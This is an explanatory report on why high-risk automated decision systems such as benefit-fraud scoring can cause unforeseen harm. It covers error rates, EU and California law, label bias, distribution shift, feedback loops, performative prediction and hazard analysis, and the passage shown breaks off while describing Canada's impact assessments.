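# Unpredictable harm from high-risk automated decision systems and how to reduce it

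## High-risk automated decision systems and the meanings of unpredictability

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about individuals or helps people make them. Public agencies use such systems to check benefit claims, banks to grant credit, and employers to sort job applications. Some systems apply rules written by people. Others use a statistical model fitted to past cases or a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text. The software may decide a case alone or only advise an official, and Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, count both as automated decision-making. They also explain that these systems are a public concern because of their scale. An official who misjudges people affects only the cases that official handles, but a system applies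 the same rules to everyone, so a small error can affect a large part of the population.

California and the European Union both call an automated decision system "high-risk" when its decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on people, though their definitions don't cover exactly the same systems.

### A benefit application that receives a score

Suppose a city pays a housing benefit and receives 1,000 applications a month. Some applications contain honest mistakes or fraud that would lead the city to pay people who are not entitled to it. The staff cannot check every file closely, so the city buys a scoring system.

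The developers of the system started with training data from several thousand old applications that investigators had examined, including each applicant's details and the investigator's finding. A program searched these cases for combinations of details that tended to go with a finding of error. The search produced a model, which is a formula that turns the details of any new application into a score, here from 0 to 100. A high score means that the application resembles old ones in which investigators found something wrong, and is not itself a finding about the applicant.

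The city then picks a threshold, say 70. The system flags every application that scores 70 or more, and an investigator opens the file. The rest go on to payment. The threshold depends on how many investigators the city has and how many wrong suspicions it will accept, not on anything in the data.

Rotterdam began using a system much like this in 2017. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, the city's model used 315 pieces of information, including age, gender and language skills, to flag suspected cheats among some 30,000 welfare recipients.

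To see how well the imaginary city's system works, suppose that investigators examine all 1,000 applications from one month, whether or not the system flagged them. They get these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application contains an error | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Application is correct | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
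| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

A true positive is a flagged application that contains an error, and a false positive is a flagged application without one. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of correct applications, which is 90 out of 900, or 10%. The false positive share is the same 90 divided by all 1,000 people in the group, or 9%.

The difference matters when comparing two groups. A second district might also have 1,000 applications, of which 400 contain errors. If the system flags one in ten of the 600 correct applications there, it produces 60 false positives. The false positive rate is then 10% in both districts, but the false positive share is 9% in the first and 6% in the second. A city official could truthfully report that honest applicants run the same risk in both districts, and a critic could truthfully report that the system wrongly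 flags 50% more people in the first. Anyone who reads an error figure should therefore check its denominator.

Overall accuracy can mislead too. The system handles 870 of the 1,000 applications correctly, or 87%, but a system that never flagged anybody would score 90%. Of the 150 people the system flags, 90 have done nothing wrong, so an investigator should expect most flagged files to be in order.

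Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. At a threshold of 80, the system might flag only 80 applications, 45 with errors and 35 without. The false positive rate would drop to about 4%, but the number of missed errors would rise from 40 to 55. In ordinary operation, the city would not know how many errors were missed, because nobody examines unflagged applications. The "not flagged" column stays empty unless investigators also check a random sample of those files.

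### What makes a system high-risk

California's definitions come from Government Code section 11546.45.5, a 2023 law that requires the state's Department of Technology to list state agencies' high-risk systems. As reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), the law defines an automated decision system as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The process must issue a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The definition excludes calculators, databases and spam filters. A system is high-risk if the decisions it assists or replaces have "a legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

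Public benefits are not among those six, but the word "including" means that the list is not exhaustive. The first example in the California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* is a system that employees rely on for recommendations to approve or deny benefits. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* for 2025 lists a tool that detects fraud in unemployment insurance. The imaginary city's system would easily fit the definition, though the law covers state agencies, not cities.

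The EU's 2024 AI Act starts from the purpose that a system's provider, or supplier, intends it to serve. A system can be labelled high-risk in two ways. The first, based on product safety law, applies to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo an outside check. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, mentions robot-assisted surgery. The second is based on a list of uses in eight areas, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under essential services, point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

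A system that only picks files for a human investigator may still "judge eligibility". The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies an almost identical system as high-risk because its flags determine which applications face further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal, even though a case handler takes over from there. Software that translates applications, or that summarises medical reports the case handler must read anyway, belongs to the same area but is not high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task. That exception does not apply to any listed system that profiles individuals, as the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, points out in *High risk AI systems*. Scoring applicants on their personal details seems clearly to be profiling.

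The two laws differ most on borderline cases. California's law classifies systems by how serious a decision's effect is, without limiting the areas it covers. The EU's law uses a closed list, which the Commission may extend, so the wording of each entry matters. For example, Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts AI that detects financial fraud, and it contains no such exemption for fraud detection in public benefits. Classification also depends heavily on a system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that promotes a high-risk use in its sales material cannot avoid classification by excluding that use in its terms of service. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

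Legal coverage also depends on how a system works. The AI Act applies only to systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and the draft guidelines state that some automated decision-making systems fall outside it. *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people. California's phrase "data analytics" may cover some of these systems. But a rule that leaves no room for discretion arguably neither assists nor replaces a discretionary decision, so a system that applies such a rule might fall outside California's definition too.

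### When the EU duties apply

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act before then to delay them. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets new start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (those on the Annex III list) and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported that day. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the same two dates and one reason for the delay: the technical standards on how to comply were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

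If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A benefit office that launches its scoring system in early 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore run it for more than three years before the duties apply. A bank that does the same with a credit-scoring model has no final deadline.

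### Four things that may be unpredictable

The Digital Omnibus lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the requirements for high-risk systems address. In the housing-benefit case, at least four things might be unpredictable: the event the score is supposed to predict, the result one applicant receives, the system's performance in use, and the harm that follows. Each calls for a different remedy. More evidence in the file helps with an uncertain event, comparing rival models exposes an arbitrary result, and live trials and monitoring reveal poor performance. Addressing harm requires studying the whole procedure, including the letters that staff send.

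In this case, the event is that an investigator opens the file and finds an error. When an application arrives, nobody at the city knows whether that would happen. The chance is one in ten among all applications and four in ten among flagged ones, but the score can't show which of the flagged applications contain errors. Other systems predict events much further in the future. California's prison department scores people on how likely they are to incur a felony arrest within three years of release on parole, and much can happen in that time that no file records.

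A system can give a predictable result about an uncertain event. Anyone who has the city's formula, the threshold and a completed application can calculate whether the system will flag it, and will get the same answer every time. Dutch municipalities had a welfare fraud scorecard that worked this way. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how it was phased out nationally in 2020, while some municipalities went on using other software that contained the same scoring spreadsheet. Applicants usually have no access to the formula. Orwat and colleagues make the general point that a system may be opaque to the people it affects, or to an oversight body, without being opaque to its developers. The result becomes unpredictable for the city itself when the supplier retrains the model and a form that used to score 73 now scores 68, or when a language model gives two different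 answers to the same file.

Suppose the city drops the score and instead picks 150 of the 1,000 applications for investigation by lottery. No one can predict whether a given applicant will be picked, but the city can easily forecast how well the lottery will perform. If 100 of the 1,000 applications contain errors, investigators should find about 15 of them, and the number will be between 8 and 22 in more than nine draws out of ten. This is far fewer than the model's 60.

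The model's 60 true positives and 90 false positives describe one month of applications, and later months may differ. If rents jump and a different kind of household starts to apply, false positives could rise to 150 or 200, even though the formula still gives the same score for the same form. Amsterdam had a similar problem with Smart Check, a tool that helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, officials followed emerging best practice and spent a vast amount of time and money, but then found in a pilot on live applications that the system was still not fair and effective. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as the end date.

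Even if the city could forecast its 90 false positives exactly, it could not tell from that number what would happen to those households. With the same model, scores and error rates, the harm depends on what staff do after a flag. If they phone and ask for a payslip, each household loses half an hour. If they suspend the benefit until the investigation ends, and investigations take eight weeks, the 90 households go without it for a combined 720 weeks, and some will fall behind on the rent.

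The Dutch childcare benefits scandal followed the harsher pattern. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authorities suspended the benefits of parents selected by their system and investigated them. The authorities also had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to prove that fraud detection covered its own costs. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusation was right. A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed this incentive, because it came from the way the authorities financed the work.

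A system can do unexpected harm even if it contains no model. Suppose the city pays the benefit in any calendar month in which the applicant earned less than 1,500 euros, and otherwise closes the claim. Every result follows from simple arithmetic. A cleaner who earns 800 euros every four weeks is paid thirteen times a year, so one month has two paydays. Her recorded income that month is 1,600 euros, and the software closes her claim, although her earnings have not changed and average about 867 euros a month. She must apply again and wait. The officials who wrote the rule could have worked this out with a calendar, but they had monthly salaries in mind. Because people wrote the whole rule, the system probably falls outside the AI Act, so the duties that begin in December 2027 would not require anyone to check for this kind of harm.

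## How a tested system can still cause unexpected harm

Developers usually test a model on past cases it was not trained on. The housing-benefit city might train its model on 4,000 past applications, score another 1,000, and compare the flags with what investigators found in those files. A good result shows that the model can reproduce the investigators' findings on similar applications. But the findings may be a poor record of what the city cares about, and next year's applicants may differ from last year's. Once the system is running, its flags also determine which files investigators open, and therefore which findings are added to the archive.

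### Limits on predicting individual lives

Some systems predict events that nobody can foresee well from the data available. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest for 160 research teams. The teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. They received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They also saw the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for others.

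The organisers scored each team with a measure called R², which is 1 minus the model's total squared error divided by the total squared error of guessing the average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and no more than 0.06 for the other four outcomes. At 0.19, the typical error is only about 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average grade for every child. Salganik and colleagues also built a simple model from four variables that an expert picked, and it did almost as well as the winners.

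Newer work has reached similar results. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-variable rule was 0.01. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as height (R² of about 0.6) and household income (0.53).

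These models predicted outcomes six years ahead, whereas social services often predict only weeks or months ahead and have records on more people. Both differences should make prediction easier. But Cantrell and colleagues point out that administrative records may hold less useful information about each person, and that a system in use must predict outcomes for a later period than its training data covers.

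*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that tested whether far more data would improve predictions. Researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The best model trained on government registers learned from about 4 million people. It identified 64% of those who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did so. A language model adapted to the task did slightly worse than an older type of model built from decision trees. More data hardly helped beyond about 100,000 training cases. A model trained on fewer than 1,000 survey cases did at least as well as those trained on the registers, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children.

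For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the American families to find out why predictions had failed. One boy, called Charles in the paper, attended an online school. The best algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. That term he had moved his schoolwork to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped it, and his grades recovered. Charles moved to the basement after he was nine, so no variable measured at that age could have recorded the change.

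Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. With X for the recorded details, Y for the outcome and f for the model, the division is:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

Prediction error has two parts. Irreducible error arises because people who look identical in the data can have different outcomes. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for such people. A better algorithm can shrink only the learning error. To shrink the irreducible error, developers have to change the task, for instance by collecting new information about people or predicting a nearer event.

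*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that an outcome that can't be predicted well with today's variables may still be predictable with better ones, and that nobody can know how much error will remain. This is a fair point, and some newer results are more encouraging. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* uses essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958, so its results may not carry over to pupils today. Sivak and colleagues tried to estimate the limit for predicting births by simulating chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Even a model with all other relevant information would make some mistakes, but the best actual models were much less accurate than that. An agency deciding whether to use a model this year needs to know how well it predicts with the data the agency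 has, and the agency can measure that.

Weak predictions may still be useful. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of screening child abuse reports, where a small gain in accuracy may keep some children out of foster care. A typical model in use ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one 70 to 80% of the time. That is better than chance, but the model still wrongly puts many families under suspicion and misses many abused children.

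The operator can detect this limit before launch by comparing the model with a very simple rule on the same cases. If the city's model finds 60 errors among its 150 flags, and a rule based only on recent changes of income finds 57, the extra modelling has added little. It is also worth checking whether quite different models fail on the same people. All five of the best register models in the Dutch contest missed the same 21% of people who had a child, which suggests that the data lacked something that none of the methods could replace. (Where equally accurate models disagree about individuals, the problem is predictive multiplicity.)

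### Labels that stand in badly for what matters

A model learns to predict a recorded outcome, called a label, which often stands in for something harder to measure. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that a healthcare system used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm's developers had used the cost of a patient's care as the label, apparently assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races, because of disparities in who seeks care and who receives it. The algorithm therefore underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from the programme.

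Suppose two patients are equally ill. The first sees a doctor regularly and costs 9,000 euros a year. The second lives far from a clinic, can't take time off work, and costs 5,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly will rank the first patient well above the second. An ordinary test would miss this problem because the predictions match the recorded costs.

The usual account treats the label as an honest mistake that a different label would fix. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises the possibility that the healthcare system really did want to cut costs. If so, the label matched the goal and the goal was the problem, so somebody has to challenge the purpose of the programme.

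Fraud is also hard to label because it depends on intent, which a file rarely shows. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as its label, which mixed deliberate fraud with honest mistakes. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm made more errors for some groups, with differences by age and disability. Counting honest mistakes as fraud can also greatly inflate a test result. Suppose a model flags 100 claims and 60 contain an inaccuracy. If one in five of those inaccuracies is deliberate, only 12 claimants committed fraud, but the test counts 60 flags as correct.

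Labels may also depend on where officials look. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of arrests, which reflect how police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, and diagnoses, which are missing for people with poor access to care. Even a category that seemed clear when the developers chose it may become unclear in use. Jussi Karlgren, in *Regulation of Unpredictable Effects of Decision Making Systems is Non-trivial*, considers this the most typical reason for classification errors. For example, one investigator may record a late payslip as an error while another waits for it to arrive.

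An operator can look for a bad label by checking what else the score predicts. Coston turns this into a statistical test. The tester names at least one acceptable outcome and one that the model should not be predicting. In the benefit office, these might be a deliberate false statement and an honest mistake. The tester adjusts the scores to each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not distort the result, and then compares the average prediction errors. The model passes only if its error is clearly lower for every acceptable outcome than for the unacceptable one. In an admissions example, the test showed that a model predicted the intended outcome better than it predicted gender, but could not show the same for race. Such a failure is inconclusive, because a sound model may also fail if there is too little data.

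A suspicious result may have a cause other than the label. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can score otherwise similar applications differently by gender even if its labels are unbiased. This may happen when the data lack a relevant fact that is more common among women, such as public service, and the model uses other details that differ by gender in its place. Bad labels and missing variables often look the same in practice but need different fixes, so before changing anything, the operator should have people examine a sample of cases directly, for example by assessing patients' health without looking at their bills.

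### Cases that differ from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it processes in use. A test on held-back cases cannot reveal it, because those cases come from the same archive as the training data. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) observes that such a test relies on the assumption that the test cases and the cases in use come from identical populations, which is often false. Applicants may start to use a different form, or write in a dialect that is rare in the archive. After a change in the law, a detail that used to indicate an error may be harmless.

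Even a change in how common the true cases are can make most flags wrong. Suppose that a model catches 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. Its developer tested it on files that investigators had opened because something looked suspicious, and half of those contained an error. The office then uses it on all applications, of which 7% contain an error. For 1,000 applications the results are:

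| | Half contain an error | 7% contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 500 | 70 |
| Flagged with an error | 300 | 42 |
| Flagged without an error | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are right | 300 of 450, or 67% | 42 of 321, or 13% |

In general, if p is the share of true cases, the share of flags that are right is 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.3(1 − p)). The model can still tell applications apart as well as before, but there are many more correct applications for it to flag by mistake. Overall accuracy even rises, from 65% to 69%, so an office that watches only that figure would think the system had improved.

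The example assumes that the 60% and the 30% stay the same when the population changes. They may well change, because files that an investigator found suspicious probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

The Dutch birth contest contains a real case of this effect. People who had a child made up 22% of the survey sample but 15% of the population. After the organisers corrected the training data, the best survey model scored 0.68 on F1, a measure that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its picks that are right. Sivak and colleagues then changed only the test group, removing people with a new child until it too matched the population, and the model's score dropped to 0.63.

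There is less evidence about how fast life-outcome models go out of date. Cantrell and colleagues drew training and test cases from one group of children at the same age, and warn that even their low scores may overstate how well a system would predict later years. How much performance drops will depend on the setting, so offices need trials on live cases, such as the pilot that exposed the weaknesses of Amsterdam's system.

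Two measures from daily work give an early sign of shift: the share of applications that the system flags, which falls from 45% to 32% in the example, and the share of flags that investigators confirm. The flag rate is available immediately, but it can stay level while the quality of the flags declines. The confirmation rate takes longer to measure and is reliable only if investigators reach their own conclusions.

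### Feedback loops

A system's decisions can change the data it later learns from. Suppose a housing inspectorate covers two areas, in each of which 10% of homes break the safety rules. By chance, its records start with 12 violations in area A and 8 in area B. The inspectorate has enough staff for 100 inspections a year and does them all in the area with more recorded violations. Inspectors find 10 violations there each year, so after three years the totals are 42 for area A and 8 for area B. A model trained on these records would rate area A as about five times as dangerous as area B, although the two are equally safe.

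Less extreme rules also leave a trace of the accident at the start:

| How the inspectorate divides 100 inspections a year | Area A after three years | Area B after three years |
|---|---|---|
| All to the area with more records | 42 | 8 |
| In proportion to existing records | 30 | 20 |
| Half to each area | 27 | 23 |

Under the proportional rule, area A gets 60 inspections and area B gets 40. Inspectors find 6 violations in A and 4 in B, which keeps the ratio of recorded violations at three to two. The inspectorate could collect hundreds of records over decades without correcting the original error.

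Each year's results also seem to confirm the model, because it predicted violations in area A and inspectors found some. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes the same risk in policing, where a prediction of crime in an area may lead officers to observe more crime and make more arrests there without preventing crime.

The inspectorate can detect the loop by dividing the number of violations found by the number of inspections. In area A, inspectors find 10 violations per 100 visits every year, which is no more than they would find in area B. But under the first rule nobody visits area B, so there is no rate to compare with area A's. The inspectorate has to reserve some visits for homes chosen at random, and accept that inspectors may find fewer violations there than at the places its model recommends.

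### When retraining settles down

In the inspection example, the model changes only what the office sees, not the homes themselves. A prediction may also influence the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

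Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises when the organisation acts on that model, and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on a case z. The performative risk is the average loss on the cases that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Organisations usually respond to changing data by retraining. They collect the cases that arose under the current model, θₜ, and choose whichever model would have done best on them:

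θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model again.

These figures adapt one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples to lending. Suppose that 70% of a risky group of borrowers would default if the bank charged everybody the same interest rate. Instead, the bank charges this group a higher rate, which adds 0.2 percentage points to the actual default rate for each point by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50%. The bank first predicts that 70% will default, and 74% do. It retrains and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. After the next retraining, 74.96% default, and the rate eventually settles at 75%. The bank's prediction is then exactly right, so nobody could tell from testing its accuracy that the bank's own pricing caused 5 of those 75 percentage points.

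Whether retraining settles in general depends on three quantities. The first is the sensitivity, ε, which limits how far the data can move when the model changes. Formally, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. (The distance between two distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to turn one into the other.) The second, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss: a larger γ means a steeper bowl with a clearer lowest point. The third, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. If all three conditions hold and

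ε < γ/β,

repeated retraining converges to a single stable model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, seven rounds are enough to cut the distance to a hundredth of its starting value. If it is 0.9, the same guarantee requires 44 rounds, or 44 years if the organisation retrains the model annually.

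*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle if any one of the conditions fails. Suppose inspectors visit a street whenever the model predicts violations. Landlords then comply, and the office records no violations. The retrained model predicts none, so the inspectors stay away and the violations return. The predictions alternate forever between violations and no violations, and each one is wrong. Researchers are still working out when other training methods settle, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) includes a problem that has no stable model.

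Retraining can also settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which, for ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Even the model with the lowest performative risk may not be good for people. Suppose the lending example includes a second group of the same size, in which 30% would default and the effect runs the other way. The average squared error is then lowest when the model predicts about 83% for the risky group, which pushes that group's actual default rate up to nearly 77%. The bank's errors shrink because the outcomes become more extreme and therefore easier to predict.

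Few operators could calculate ε, since they do not know how people would react to a model they have never used. But they can compare successive versions of the model. If each retraining changes the scores of a fixed set of test files less than the last one did, the system is probably settling. If the changes grow or alternate, the operator should stop retraining automatically and find out how the decisions are affecting the data. To learn whether the decisions also cause harm, the bank would need to offer some similar borrowers the ordinary rate and compare how many default.

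### Parts that each work as designed

Harm can also arise when nothing is broken. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and other industrial disasters. He argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways their designers and operators did not foresee. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly or automatically for anyone to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

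Suppose a tenant who receives benefits moves house on 3 March and reports her new address to the benefit office the next day. The office's address register passes changes to its mailing software on the first of each month. On 10 March, back pay from her employer raises her recorded income, and the office's model correctly flags the change. The mailing software then sends a request for payslips to her old address. Another program closes her claim on 24 March because she has not replied within 14 days. The mailing software receives her new address on 1 April. The register, the model and the other programs all did what their specifications required, and each would pass its own test.

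*When is automated decision making legitimate?* recounts a real case involving a system that decided whether sick people qualified for a state-funded carer. The form included a question about foot problems. For one man, an amputee, an assessor truthfully entered that he had none. The software processed the answer correctly, but the form had no place to record the amputation.

Karlgren argues that a tested system can still cause unexpected harm because separate groups of people design the algorithm, choose its data, fill in missing values, install it, train the staff and update it, and each of these steps affects the results. The effects may extend beyond one organisation if many use the same model, because a person it rejects in one place may be rejected by all of them.

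How far Perrow's theory applies here is uncertain, because his evidence came mainly from industrial accidents, and complexity and coupling are hard to measure. Researchers such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled, and found that good training and constant checking kept accidents rare. Unlike reactor operators, benefit offices can usually delay a decision. A rule that staff must reach the tenant by phone before closing a claim would have prevented the harm without changing the model.

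Tests of individual parts will not reveal these problems, so an operator has to follow whole cases from application to payment. Warning signs would include a rise in claims closed for "no reply" and complaints that staff keep passing between teams. A lack of complaints means little because, as Karlgren notes, people who lose a job or a loan often don't know that software ranked them, and may never notice the harm.

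### The argument from undecidability

Unpredictability is unavoidable in principle, according to a more general argument. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

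Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it would ever reject an eligible applicant. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P, ignores its output and, if P stops, rejects an eligible applicant. The second program rejects such an applicant only if P stops, so the checker could decide whether P stops for every P, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a single procedure that would have to work for all programs, including ones that run forever. An operator needs to know about only one model. A scoring formula takes a fixed list of details, performs a fixed number of steps and stops. If it has 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,048,576 possible applications, and a computer can check every one. Rotterdam's model used 315 pieces of information. Even if each were a yes-or-no question, the number of combinations would have 95 digits,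 far too many to check in practice. Checking them all is still possible in principle, and for simple formulas an analyst can prove some properties without doing so. For example, if every missed deadline adds 5 points to a score, an analyst can prove that an extra missed deadline never lowers it.

An operator can test a complicated model on a random sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen applications produce no wrongful rejections, the operator can be 95% confident that the model wrongly rejects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 applications of that kind. This works even if nobody understands the model's internal calculations. It also works for a language model that gives varying answers, provided that the test samples the answers too. But the test does not rule out rare failures, and its result holds only for that version of the model and that population of applicants, so the operator has to repeat it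 when either changes.

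## Foreseeing harms before launch

Random tests can estimate how often a model rejects eligible applicants, but only if someone has already identified wrongful rejection as a harm to measure. The tests also miss problems outside the model, such as a letter sent to an old address. Organisations have two main procedures for finding such problems before launch. A hazard analysis is a step-by-step search for ways the whole system, including its staff and procedures, could reach a harmful state. Engineers have long used it on aircraft and other dangerous machinery. An impact assessment is a written examination of whom the system could harm and how. Public agencies are more familiar with impact assessments because several governments require them.

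### Hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). With older methods, analysts mostly look for parts that might break. With STPA, they start from the harm and work backwards, because an accident can happen even when every part works as designed (Perrow's "normal accidents"). *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and quotes her observation that nearly all serious accidents involving software over two decades came from flawed requirements, not coding errors.

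STPA has four steps, which the housing-benefit office could follow before it launches its scoring system.

First, the team names the losses it wants to avoid, such as the eviction of an eligible household, and the hazards that lead to them. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. Here the hazard is that the city is withholding money from an eligible household, and the worst case is that the household has no savings and owes rent on Friday. Because the city can control how long it withholds money but not how much a household has saved, the team turns the hazard into a constraint that the city must never withhold payment from an eligible household for more than seven days.

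Second, the team draws the control structure, a map of who directs what and what feedback they get. The council sets the rules and the budget, a manager sets the threshold, the model flags applications, investigators suspend or release payments, and a payment program sends the money. According to Dobbe, any controller, whether a person or a program, needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the situation, and a reasonably accurate picture of how the process works. This step often reveals gaps. For example, the investigators may have no way to see whether payments restarted after they cleared a file.

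Third, the team takes each action on the map and asks how it could be unsafe. Dobbe gives four kinds of control error, shown here for the decision to suspend a benefit:

| Kind of error | Example in the benefit office |
|---|---|
| Someone takes an unsafe action | An investigator suspends the benefit of a household whose application is correct |
| Nobody takes a necessary action | Payments continue after an investigator has proved that the applicant doesn't live at the address |
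| The timing is wrong | The suspension starts before the household receives the letter about it |
| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The suspension continues after the investigator has cleared the file |

Fourth, the team looks for causes. A suspension might outlast the investigation because investigators close the case in one program, but the payment program needs a separate instruction that nobody sends. Or the manager might have a savings target and little reason to follow up on late payments. Each cause suggests a requirement. The payment program could restart payments automatically after seven days unless an investigator enters a reason, and the city could exclude suspended payments from its savings figures.

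These measures assume that the model will wrongly flag some applicants, so the team doesn't need to predict which ones. With them in place, a wrongly flagged household has to make a phone call instead of losing eight weeks' rent. Dobbe also argues that people should expect AI models to fail and should examine the safeguards instead. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Dobbe finds that the designers did not consider what a wrong accusation would do to a family. If they had included the family's finances and health in their analysis, they could have ruled out accusations that lacked proper justification or a way to contest them.

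The result depends heavily on who takes part. A team of only investigators might list overpayment as a loss and forget eviction. Dobbe warns that safety methods, like any others, can serve irresponsible ends, and wants the people at risk to have a say. An analysis also goes out of date, because staff under pressure to save money gradually abandon precautions. If the city later cuts its investigators from ten to six, it should repeat the third and fourth steps, even if the model hasn't changed.

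### Impact assessments in Canada and the EU

Canada's federal government has required impact assessments since 2020 under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive covers software that makes or assists administrative decisions, including software that follows fixed rules. Before putting a system into production, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire of about a hundred questions, and publish the results. Some questions are about risk, including whether the people affected are especially vulnerable, whether the software replaces human judgment, how long the effects last, and whether the department can reverse them. Others are about precautions, such as consultation, checks on the data and ways to challenge a decision.

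The questionnaire answers produce a percentage score that places the system at one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. Software may make the decision without a person at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. From Level II upwards, the department must have qualified experts review the system. A Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee responsible for the directive.

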